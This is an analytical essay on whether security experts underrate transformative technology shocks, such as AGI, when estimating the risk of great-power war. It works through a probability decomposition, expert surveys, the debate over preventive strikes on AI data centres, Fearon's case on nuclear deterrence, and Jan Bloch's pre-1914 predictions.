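# Do Security Experts Underrate Transformative Technology Shocks?

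## The dispute and how past cases can test it

Great-power war is large-scale fighting between two or more of the strongest states of the day. Such wars are rare, so anyone estimating the probability of another must rely on more than past frequency. Security specialists (scholars, officers, officials and regional experts) draw on the history and politics of states, such as old crises, alliances and disputed territory. AI-focused analysts, whatever their training, start from the progress they expect in artificial intelligence and ask how it would affect relations between states. They often arrive at a higher risk of war, and they attribute the difference to specialists reasoning from past crises and so missing sudden technological change.

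That explanation is partly a claim about history, so it can be checked. Military technology has changed suddenly before, and experts at the time wrote down what they expected, which can now be compared with what happened.

### Two groups that overlap

The labels describe where an estimate starts, and one person can belong to both groups. Henry Kissinger, the best-known American practitioner of great-power diplomacy, co-wrote a book late in life that treats advanced AI as a decisive factor in world politics. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, criticises that book as riddled with contradiction. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of technological prediction, finds AI experts themselves deeply divided over whether AI will transform society at all.

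Surveys also suggest that security practitioners have noticed AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American practitioners, 87% of them current or former government employees. The median respondent expected human-level AI around 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. In their written answers, they agreed almost unanimously that their own community underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Recruitment probably explains why respondents expected fast progress but said their colleagues did not. The researchers found respondents through professional networks, and more than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, so the colleagues they criticized are mostly missing from the sample.

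A broader group gave a similar answer in a poll of 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 58% expected human-level AI by 2036 and more than 40% expected another world war by then. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 40% of respondents put the chance of world war at 55% and the other 60% put it at 5%, then 40% "expect" the war, but the average probability is 25%.

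None of this settles whether specialists underrate a technology shock. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2035 and still ignore it when estimating the risk of war over Taiwan. The academic literature gives some reason to suspect that specialists do this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular domains. However, Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, surveyed foreign-policy and AI experts in 2026 and found that respondents think the risks of military AI make great-power conflict more likely. They report that answer only for the whole group, so it does not show whether the security specialists see less danger than the AI researchers.

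### The terms

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. If rival states have gone through 40 crises of a certain kind and two ended in war, the base rate of war for such crises is 5%. Most arguments about a base rate are about which past cases are comparable.

A *technology shock* is a new technology that changes military power faster than past trends would suggest. The atomic bomb is the standard example. In August 1945, a single aircraft could do as much damage to a city as had previously required hundreds.

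A *structural break* is a point after which the pattern that produced past data no longer holds. A forecast of the number of working horses in 1930 based on counts from the 1890s would have been badly wrong, because motor vehicles had reduced the need for horses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) predicts such a break in technological progress, with a century's worth occurring in about a decade if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. But a technology shock does not necessarily cause a structural break in the frequency of war. A new weapon can transform the balance of power without much changing how often crises turn into wars.

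A *preventive war* is one that a state starts to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. The Israeli and American attack on Iran's nuclear programme in the summer of 2025 fits this definition if it was meant to stop Iran from getting a weapon it did not yet have. In the AI debate, the fear is that a state might attack a rival that seems about to gain an unbeatable lead.

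*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Such a system could draft a treaty, plan a supply route, debug guidance software and do most other mental work as well as a capable person, whereas a program that only plays chess is not AGI, even if it beats every human. Definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues require "most" cognitive tasks, while the Atlantic Council's survey asked about "any task", a higher bar. As a result, two people who agree about the technology can still forecast different dates for AGI.

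### Splitting the estimate

An estimate of war risk that allows for a technology shock has three parts, all for the same period, say the next ten years:

- *s* is the chance that a shock comes;
- *w1* is the risk of war if it comes;
- *w0* is the risk of war if it does not.

The total is an average of the two risks of war, weighted by how likely each situation is:

total risk = s × w1 + (1 − s) × w0

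In an invented example, the risk of war is 5% without a shock and 20% with one. A specialist who puts the probability of a shock, *s*, at 5% gets a total risk of 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5%, or 5.75%. An AI-focused analyst who sets *s* at 60% gets 0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 5%, or 14%. The two agree on the risk of war with and without a shock, so the entire gap between their totals, a factor of nearly two and a half, comes from *s*.

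If *w1* and *w0* are both 5%, the total is 5% whatever the value of *s*, so the two can disagree about AI timelines without disagreeing about the risk of war. The formula can also be written as w0 + s × (w1 − w0), which shows that the chance of a shock matters only in proportion to the extra danger a shock brings. That extra danger could be negative. Rendall and colleagues mention ways AGI might promote peace, including economic growth and better monitoring of arms agreements. With *w1* at 3% and *w0* at 5%, raising *s* from 5% to 60% lowers the total from 4.9% to 3.8%.

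The AI-focused argument therefore has to show both that specialists set *s* too low and that a shock raises the risk of war by enough to matter. Evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second, because a specialist could be wrong about AI by twenty years and still be right about war.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows such a split in real forecasts. In May and June 2026 the institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of AI experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If those two scenarios were the only ones, raising the chance of rapid progress from 5% to 60% would raise the total from 1.2% to 3.4%. The question was about catastrophe, not war, so the numbers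 cannot stand in for *w0* and *w1*, but they show that experts can answer in this form. In 2023 the institute had done the same exercise in another setting, bringing together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out which underlying beliefs caused their disagreement.

The formula has three complications. The first is that a base rate counted from past crises already includes the effect of any past shocks. If shocks came in 5% of past decades, with the invented risks above, an accurate count would find war in 5.75% of decades, not 5%. A specialist who uses that figure has therefore allowed for shocks at their historical frequency, even if she didn't intend to. To show that she underrates them, her critic has to argue that shocks are more likely now than in the past, or that the coming one would be more dangerous than earlier ones. Either would be a structural break and would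 need its own evidence.

*s* is the probability of a shock, meaning a fast change in military power, and AGI might arrive without producing one. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, assumes AGI arrives but argues that possessing it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks for the technology at a tolerable cost, and might sometimes fail. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in the period, and a 50% chance of changing military power quickly if it does, the part of *s* that comes from AGI is 30%, and the total in the first example falls from 14% to 9.5%.

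Finally, *w1* can exceed *w0* even if the technology causes no wars. Hostile states spend more on weapons research and also fight more, so their rivalry would tend to make shocks and wars occur together. A comparison of periods with and without new weapons would then show a gap between *w1* and *w0*, but that gap would not by itself support the AI-focused argument, which is that the shock itself adds danger.

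### What to ask of a past technology

Anyone who tests the argument on a military technology whose outcome is known has to keep four questions apart:

1. Who foresaw the technology, and how long in advance?
2. How well did it perform as a weapon?
3. How did it affect the conduct of war, that is, how states fought?
4. How did it affect the likelihood of war, that is, whether they fought at all?

The answers can differ. A weapon can do everything its designers promised and still change campaigns little, because the enemy digs in, disperses or copies it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise argues that the country that builds AGI would probably gain military advantages, but that war is competitive, opponents adapt, and observers can easily overstate what a first mover gains. A weapon can also transform how a war is fought without detectably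 influencing the decision to start it.

Foresight bears on *s*. If the specialists of a period regularly failed to see shocks coming, there is some reason to think their successors will too. Who foresaw the shocks matters as much as whether anyone did, because the AI-focused argument implies that technologists see them coming and students of politics do not. Performance and conduct together determine whether there was a shock at all or only a new machine. Only the last question bears on the gap between *w1* and *w0*, and it is the hardest to answer because it requires a judgement about wars that did not happen.

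Confusing the third question with the fourth weakens the argument most. Many cases in which generals failed to foresee what a new gun would do to their infantry are evidence that experts misjudge how wars are fought. But these cases alone don't show whether experts misjudged the risk of war, which is what an estimate of great-power war measures.

### Choosing the cases

An expert's forecast about a new technology can have four results: the expert correctly foresees a shock, misses one, raises a false alarm about one that never comes, or correctly dismisses a technology that goes nowhere. Misses are memorable, and a critic of specialists can collect dozens of them, but those stories cover only one of the four results. Correct dismissals are especially hard to find because people rarely write histories of weapons that failed to matter.

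Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inventors propose 100 weapons and 10 turn out to be shocks. Two groups of experts judge all 100 in advance.

| | Cautious group | Eager group |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks foreseen | 4 | 9 |
| Shocks missed | 6 | 1 |
| False alarms | 6 | 41 |
| Correct dismissals | 84 | 49 |

The cautious group missed six of the ten shocks, often because it picked the wrong weapons, but it did not underrate how common shocks are, since it predicted ten and ten occurred. The eager group predicted fifty and was right 18% of the time. A historian who studies only the ten shocks will miss these false alarms and conclude that the eager group had much better judgment. Missing six shocks out of ten is compatible with a perfectly accurate *s*. To show that specialists set *s* too low, we would need to find that they predicted fewer shocks in total than occurred. One might still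 prefer to follow the eager group's warnings because a missed shock does far more harm than a false alarm. That harm is a reason to prepare for a shock, but it doesn't make one more likely.

Choosing cases by fame biases the sample. A paper on international security from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses steamships, quinine and the stirrup to illustrate how technology shapes power. Steamships and quinine extended the military reach of European empires, and some historians credit the stirrup with reshaping medieval society. These examples reasonably illustrate what technology *can* do, but they are useless for estimating how often it does so, because each was chosen for its large effect. Fame also distorts *w1*. People remember weapons that a great war made notorious, so a list of such weapons will make it look as if new technology and great wars regularly occur together.

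Machine guns, submarines, bombers, atomic bombs, precision weapons and drones are all famous too, so nobody should estimate *s* from them. They can show how the four answers related to one another in each case, and whether the experts who were wrong underrated the weapon or overrated it. A fair estimate of how often experts miss a shock needs a list of predictions compiled before the outcomes were known.

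Even a complete list of shocks would leave *w1* uncertain, because there have been so few. If the true risk of a great-power war after a shock were 5%, there would be a 77% chance that five shocks would all pass without one; if the risk were 20%, the chance would still be 33%. Five peaceful cases would therefore favour the lower figure by only a little more than two to one. An analyst who began with strong reasons to believe the higher figure could keep most of that belief, and the dispute would then be about how good those reasons were.

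## What AI-focused analysts claim and how security specialists answer

AI-focused analysts base a high *w1* mainly on a theory of what governments would do if a rival were about to build a machine far more capable than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out much of this theory in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, presented similar ideas in *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, focuses on how rival states would respond.

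Combined, and with the complaint about specialists added, their case has six premises:

1. AGI could arrive within a few years and then speed up its own development, so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, soon follows.
2. A state with a short lead could turn it into a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals.
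3. Rival governments would see this coming and fear for their survival.
4. Some of them would attack the leader's AI programme rather than wait.
5. Such an attack between nuclear powers could grow into a great-power war.
6. Security specialists leave most of this out of their estimates, because they reason from past crises and no past crisis looked like it.

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claims about the military lead. Jon Lindsay, who teaches international affairs at Georgia Tech, quotes him in an essay for Perry World House as expecting AGI to bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" and to be capable of overthrowing the US government. Lindsay's extract from *AI 2027* is more tentative and consists largely of questions that trouble defence officials in the story, such as whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent unable to defend itself against cyberattack.

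The prediction of an attack comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their argument that great powers would fear for their survival if one rival developed superintelligence alone, and would forcibly prevent it. They would use cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on the project's computers and power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will deter states from trying to develop superintelligence alone, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack, so their theory allows for a tense peace as well as a war.

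The first two premises concern *s*, the chance of a fast change in military power, and the next three concern *w1*, the risk of war if that change happens. The complaint about specialists could be true even if every other premise were false.

### Whether specialists ignore AI

People who make that complaint sometimes mean that specialists ignore advanced AI, and sometimes that they expect it to bring only small improvements. The first charge is hard to sustain after the publications of 2025 and 2026. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about where the danger lies, but all treat AGI as a serious question for states. Perry World House and RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the US government, commissioned their papers. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long, murky period before AGI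 in which states misjudge one another, so she sees some merit in a faster and more open race. Miles Brundage thinks that racing itself invites disaster. He expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, a forecast as bold as many from AI-focused analysts.

Security specialists have since published more on AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) discuss the transition to AGI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND. Stokes and Remler (2026) urge the US government to talk to China about military AI. Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report on AGI for CNAS examines five ways the technology could shift power between the two countries, including economic growth, new military capabilities and a loss of control over the AI itself. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson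 (2026) expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade and expects a total disruption of strategic thought. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

These publications don't show what the average specialist thinks. RAND's AGI initiative is funded partly by gifts from or through Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom also support work on the risks of AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and the volume's sceptical chapter by the political scientist James Fearon is some evidence for this. But some of this work exists because people already worried about AI paid for it. Stokes complains that the effect of AGI on US-China competition has received too little rigorous attention, and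 specialists on Taiwan or Kashmir may not have read any of these publications.

### Why officials might expect small improvements

The milder complaint rests largely on the recollections of people who have worked inside government. Teddy Collins spent five years at the AI company DeepMind before joining the Biden White House, where he helped write the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview he co-hosted, Collins recalled defence and intelligence officials assuring him that they understood AI would be a very big deal. They would then say that AI might speed up one well-defined process by 30% in the next 18 months. Collins thought they often overlooked the small chance of something far more transformative.

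That is weak evidence about *s*. An official who answers a question about the next 18 months hasn't said what she expects in 2035. If AI sped up the same process by 30% every 18 months for ten years, the process would end up nearly six times as fast. It is more telling that the officials thought about tasks they already performed, while the AI-focused argument is mostly about capabilities that no armed force has yet.

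Richard Danzig, the guest in the interview and a former Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, attributes the habit to how bureaucracies weigh priorities. He compares them to AI models, which contain *weights*, numbers that determine how much each input influences the result. In his analogy, the Army gives most weight to land warfare and the Navy to the sea, but the United States has no separate cyber service, so cyber counts for too little when the services compete over budgets and promotions. Staff from the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, typically spend two or three years at Cyber Command and then return to intelligence careers. A business that neglected a new technology might lose its customers to a start-up, but the US Navy faces no such pressure because nobody can set up a competing one.

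Danzig adds that people first use a new technology to do their old work better. When IBM introduced its personal computer, the lawyers at his firm thought it would be great for word processing. Armed forces similarly think of AI as a way to help pilots or intelligence analysts.

This explains slow action better than it explains low forecasts. An admiral could expect AGI by 2032 and still defend the shipbuilding budget, because the Navy promotes officers who defend it. Danzig himself says the Pentagon is well aware of AI and doesn't need a wake-up call: "What they need to do is to get out of bed." If he is right, the United States is badly prepared for a shock, but its specialists haven't necessarily set *s* too low.

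Danzig is also sceptical of the AI-focused premise that AGI will arrive as a single event, though he expects change comparable to the shift from feudalism to capitalism, compressed into perhaps less than a decade. He calls AI "spiky" because it advances quickly at some tasks and lags at others, and he says much depends on how well people and institutions absorb it. He has also seen officials use the promise of a breakthrough as a reason to wait. In the 1990s he wanted to vaccinate some American troops against anthrax, but members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg had to tell them that no such vaccine was coming.

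On this view, *s* could be high even if AGI never arrives. A state that is first to use a new model for finding software flaws can repair its own systems and plant hidden access in a rival's. Danzig calls this first-mover advantage significant but perishable, so it could qualify as a shock without being decisive. The effect on *w1* is harder to judge. If progress is uneven, there may be no obvious last chance for a rival to strike before it loses for good. The CNAS report similarly suggests that AGI's emergence might be neither discrete nor observable. But Kreps considers this kind of murky period the most dangerous, so an uneven arrival could raise or lower the risk of war.

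### How quickly armed forces could use AGI

Even a sudden laboratory breakthrough would take time to reach the battlefield. Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant design for a drone swarm. People would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small production decisions, and an armed force would then have to reorganise around the new weapon. The people involved want different things and withhold information. Fearon doesn't think greater intelligence would remove those obstacles, because they come from conflicting interests as much as from ignorance.

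Such a delay lowers *s* for any fixed period. Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in the next ten years, spread evenly across them, and that armed forces need five years to turn it into military power. AGI would then have to arrive in the first five years to produce a shock within the decade, so its contribution to *s* would be 30%. If AGI arrived later in the decade, the shock would come in the following one.

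AI-focused analysts can answer that AGI would take over much of the engineering and planning, so past delays are a poor guide to future ones. This is most convincing for cyber weapons, which don't need factories, and least convincing for anything that needs steel, trained crews or a rival department's consent. A government that puts all its effort into reaching AGI first may also neglect the AI it already has. CNAS therefore recommends balancing near-term and long-term bets, and Danzig wants the Pentagon to focus on the present.

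### Planning for the worst

A government can prepare for a shock without expecting one. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that the attacks of September 11 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine overturned Joe Biden's hope for stable relations with Moscow. They argue that policymakers in such cases could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those forces might take. They want leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, to be ready to change their plans this decade.

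This argument doesn't depend on a high *s*. If preparations cost $1 billion and would save $50 billion if a shock occurred, they are worthwhile whenever *s* is above 2%. The specialist with an *s* of 5% and the AI-focused analyst with 60% should both want them. Chorev and Predd's examples are all surprises that did occur, so they don't show how often to expect one, but the argument for insurance still holds.

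Analysts still have to decide how bad the worst case is. Fearon compares parts of the AGI debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players invent the rules as they go. He writes that if analysts may credit AGI with any power that physics permits, no defence is possible, and the only rational policy is to destroy all AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI first would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He therefore tries to identify what AGI could *not* do.

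### Whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon spends most of his chapter arguing against the idea of a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state with a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, is therefore extremely dangerous to invade, however weak it is otherwise. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' population, and a minuscule economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. AGI could double a rival's economy or perfect its drones without changing this. To escape retaliation, the rival would have to destroy the arsenal before anyone could use it, or intercept nearly every weapon launched.

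A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. AGI might analyse the sensor data very well, but the attack would still depend on a huge amount of hardware. If it required 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, it would succeed only 37% of the time. If each step were 99.99% reliable, it would still fail nearly one time in ten, and the attacker could then lose several cities. A cyberattack would avoid the need for some of that hardware. But Fearon expects any damage to an enemy's command system to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender can also *air-gap* its systems, keeping them physically separate from outside networks.

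No one could test such a strike either. Engineers can improve an air-traffic system because it runs every day and they see where it fails, whereas an attack on a particular arsenal happens once. The AGI would have to estimate the chance of success from simulations full of assumptions, and its owners would struggle to tell whether the estimate was any good. This may be Fearon's best point, because it would hold even if the estimate were correct. A president would still have to risk several cities on a figure that nobody could check. But a president who had seen the system succeed at everything else might trust it here too.

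Fearon thinks the obstacles to a perfect missile defence are even greater. An opponent can add decoys and hypersonic missiles, which change course in flight, until the defender can no longer track them all. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other routes open. A state could smuggle in small nuclear devices, just as smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. He notes that Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

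A defender wouldn't need its own AGI for most of these countermeasures. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no machine can predict the choice before the order goes out. If better sensors made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. American missile defences already appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. But countermeasures take time, and some are dangerous. A missile that needs no contact after launch is safe from hackers, but its owners can't call it off. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore deterrence would carry its own risks.

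Rendall and colleagues accuse Fearon of discounting superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. They reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet they existed. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm an arsenal might resemble gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't make a successful strike likely. Some of Fearon's limits, like the coin toss, apply to any level of intelligence, while others, such as the safety of an air gap, depend on the people who maintain it. Fearon concedes that an AGI capable of controlling minds would defeat most of his defences.

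His argument is about *w1* more than *s*. He allows that AGI might give its first users a real battlefield advantage, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Either might count as a fast change in military power. But he denies that either would leave a nuclear-armed rival helpless, which removes much of the reason to start a war over AGI.

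Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater chance of nuclear war. Such a confrontation could happen over Taiwan with or without AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. Fearon partly agrees. His guess is that a planned first strike is unlikely, and he thinks mutual fear during a crisis is the likelier danger. Karl Mueller of RAND similarly thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do. The two sides are closer here than their conclusions suggest, but they still disagree about how often frightened leaders act on mistaken beliefs.

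### The charge of apocalyptic thinking

Lindsay's objection is more basic, because he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He admits that this opinion is unpopular. He argues that machines cannot supply the goals and values that guide military judgement because they do not care about anything. He compares talk of a godlike machine that will save the faithful or destroy everyone to religious prophecy. He also sees a financial motive, since AI companies and defence contractors can use promises of paradise and the threat of a Chinese victory to sell products.

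A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Lindsay's near-zero estimate is also for a single system that exceeds people in *all* areas, and *s* requires much less than that. A program with no judgement might still disable an enemy's radar network. Lindsay accepts that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks, so he could consistently combine a near-zero chance of AGI with a substantial *s*. CNAS staff writing in The Dispatch (2025) take a more moderate position, arguing that nobody knows whether AGI is possible and that humility is therefore the place to start.

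Lindsay fears that governments will expect too much from AI, miscalculate, and stumble into long wars that it fails to win for them. Neither side emphasises how this affects the estimate of war. Widespread belief in a technology shock could cause such a war even if no shock occurred, so the risk raises *w0*. Someone who considers AGI a fantasy may therefore still have good reason to worry more about war. In the invented example from the previous section, the specialist's total was 5.75%. If exaggerated hopes for AI raised *w0* from 5% to 8%, her total would rise to 8.6%, even with the chance of a shock still at 5%.

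### Disbelief and preventive attack

The AI-focused argument depends on governments taking superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, yet the analysts who make it complain that governments' advisers don't take it seriously at all. Both can be true if opinion changes in time, as it does in *AI 2027*, where officials give serious thought to dangers that were hypothetical a year earlier. Rendall and colleagues consider the case where opinion doesn't change. They write that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research, and cite work by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, among others, in support.

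The effect could be large. Let *b* be the chance that, if a shock comes, governments believe in it early enough to act. Suppose the risk of war is then 30%, compared with 5% if they don't believe in it:

w1 = b × 30% + (1 − b) × 5%

If *b* is 60%, *w1* is 20%, as in the earlier example. If *b* is 20%, *w1* drops to 10%, and the AI-focused analyst's total falls from 14% to 8%. A specialist who greatly underrates AI might therefore estimate the risk of war almost correctly if the leaders she studies make the same mistake.

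Rendall and colleagues don't regard disbelief in superintelligence as a safeguard. They fear that the same complacency would lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Disbelief could also end abruptly. A government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Donald Trump already proclaims that whoever wins AI wins, although he may be thinking of markets and chips rather than superintelligence. War could also start without either side believing in superintelligence. Governments can't count an AI system's abilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win. One of them might also enter a crisis unaware that hackers had already compromised its forces.

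Stokes's CNAS report is the clearest sign that some security specialists now treat preventive attack as an open question. He wants officials to use a simulated crisis to work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes says that sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. The article nonetheless treats his report as a call for air strikes. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, took the discussion as a threat. It called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism and warned that the idea could enter official policy, since CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House.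 Planning for the worst can thus alarm the rival it is meant to guard against, and anyone adopting Chorev and Predd's kind of insurance has to account for that risk.

The report is good evidence against the claim that specialists ignore AI, but much weaker evidence for a high *w1*. We can't infer from an analyst's list of options whether a president would choose the last one. Iranian missiles have hit Amazon cloud data centres, but Iran fired them during an existing conflict with the United States. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres in peacetime because of what they might later produce would be a very different decision.

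## Machine guns, trenches and submarines before 1914

Jan Bloch, a banker and railway financier in Russian-ruled Warsaw, spent about ten years working out what a war between the great powers would be like. His six volumes appeared in Russian in 1898, and an English translation of the last one, *The Future of War in Its Technical, Economic and Political Relations*, followed in 1899. The translation opens with a long interview by the British journalist W. T. Stead, where Bloch's argument is stated most clearly. Stead called the interview a free rendering of their conversations, so some of the wording is probably his.

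Bloch fits the AI-focused argument less well than he first appears to. That argument would lead us to expect an outsider who started from the technology and saw what the professionals missed. Bloch had no military experience, but he took his facts from the professionals, reading officers' books and then discussing his conclusions with officers from many countries. By his account, they mostly agreed with him about how armies would fight, but they didn't agree that war had become impossible.

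### Bloch's reasoning

Bloch began with the magazine rifle, which let a soldier fire half a dozen shots without reloading. He reckoned that an ordinary soldier could fire twelve times as many shots per minute as in 1870. The new bullets also flew flatter. An old bullet travelled in an arc and endangered only people near where it landed, while a new one stayed about five feet above the ground and could kill anyone in its path for a mile or more. Smokeless powder kept the shooter hidden. Bloch thought these changes mattered more than the machine gun. When a British-led force destroyed a Sudanese army at Omdurman in 1898, he credited the rifle rather than the Maxim gun.

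He then estimated that 100 defenders in a trench would hit 336 of 400 attackers crossing the last 300 yards of open ground, leaving 64 to face 100 men under cover. An attacker would therefore need about eight times the defender's numbers, and modern artillery would make the approach deadlier still.

Bloch therefore expected soldiers to dig trenches. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," he said. Battles would last for days and probably settle nothing, because neither army could drive the other off the field. He cited Helmuth von Moltke, who had directed Prussia's victory over France in 1870, as expecting the next great war to last at least two years. The armies would also be hard to control, because a war between the two European alliances would put ten million men under arms, many of them reservists, and sharpshooters would pick off their officers first.

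The last step in Bloch's argument was economic. Feeding ten million soldiers would cost £4 million a day, or £1.46 billion a year, more than the £1.25 billion he estimated for every European war from Waterloo to 1878 combined. Mobilisation would also take men from the farms and trains from the food trade. Even in peacetime, Germany's 1895 wheat harvest alone would have left the country without bread for 102 days of the year. Prices would soar, industry would stop, and hungry crowds in the cities would turn on their governments, so the war would end in famine and revolution before anyone won it.

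Some of his evidence was poor. To show that the new bullets killed about 40% of the people they hit, he used a single incident in which soldiers fired ten shots into a dense crowd of rioting miners from 80 paces or less. But his main conclusion could hold even if his estimates were far off. If the 100 men in the trench hit only half as many attackers as he estimated, they could still stop a force of their own size.

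### What he meant by "impossible"

Bloch argued that great-power war no longer made sense as a policy. He told Stead that "there will be no war in the future", but when Stead objected that nations might fight anyway, Bloch conceded that they might. He meant that no modern state could expect to defeat a comparable enemy on the battlefield, and that even the winner would wreck its economy and society. He called war impossible "except at the price of suicide". In his preface he also admitted that war might still break out suddenly, even against the wishes of the people who took part in it.

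He was right about much of how the First World War would be fought. By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland. The war lasted more than four years, and the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires did not survive it. But he was too pessimistic about endurance. He doubted that excitable city-dwellers would put up with hunger and doubled food prices for long, but they did so for years. He expected Russia, which exported grain, to bear a war better than its neighbours, yet revolution came there first, after bread ran short in the capital. He also described a belt of ground between the armies that no living being could cross. By 1918 attackers were crossing it using better artillery methods, tanks and new infantry tactics.

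Bloch's conclusion about policy also assumed that leaders would see what he saw. A government that expects to win by Christmas doesn't think it is committing suicide. In the formula for war risk, Bloch foresaw a technology shock and concluded that it would make *w1* very low. The war showed that he was wrong to call it "impossible", and that someone can foresee the trenches sixteen years ahead and still be bad at predicting whether war will happen. One great war can't show that the new weapons failed to make leaders more cautious, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

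### How officers answered him

The Russian Ministry of War examined the book after the Tsar passed it on. Bloch told Stead that the ministry's council of experts had found some mistakes but wanted every staff officer to have a copy. The only serious dispute was over the bayonet, which General Dragomirov, a veteran of the old school, insisted would always decide battles. Bloch answered that bayonets had caused only 1% of German deaths in the war of 1870–71.

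The military historian Michael Howard, whose article *Men against Fire* (1984) is about expectations of war in 1914, writes in The National Interest's *The Great War* that military professionals knew all about the defensive power of the new weapons, but not yet how to overcome it. Most had heard of Bloch, even if they hadn't read him. They agreed with him that no economy could stand a prolonged war, and inferred that the war would have to be short. Alfred von Schlieffen, who planned Germany's attack in the west, wanted a quick victory because, as The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) explains, Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined France and Russia.

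Bloch and Schlieffen both believed that modern economies could not sustain a long war. Bloch concluded that there should be no war, and Schlieffen that Germany must win quickly. Both knew the firepower figures, but their conclusions also depended on this economic belief. It was wrong, or at least off by several years, because governments were able to borrow, ration and print money on a scale that neither man had imagined.

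Officers still had to get men across ground swept by fire, and many thought the answer was morale. Bailey writes in *1905 Future War 10 Year Perspective* that armies that studied the Russo-Japanese War repeated the maxim that the moral is to the physical as three to one, and that many critics complained that Bloch had ignored the human spirit. Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". Van Evera (1984), who quotes him, considers this "cult of the offensive" a cause of the First World War.

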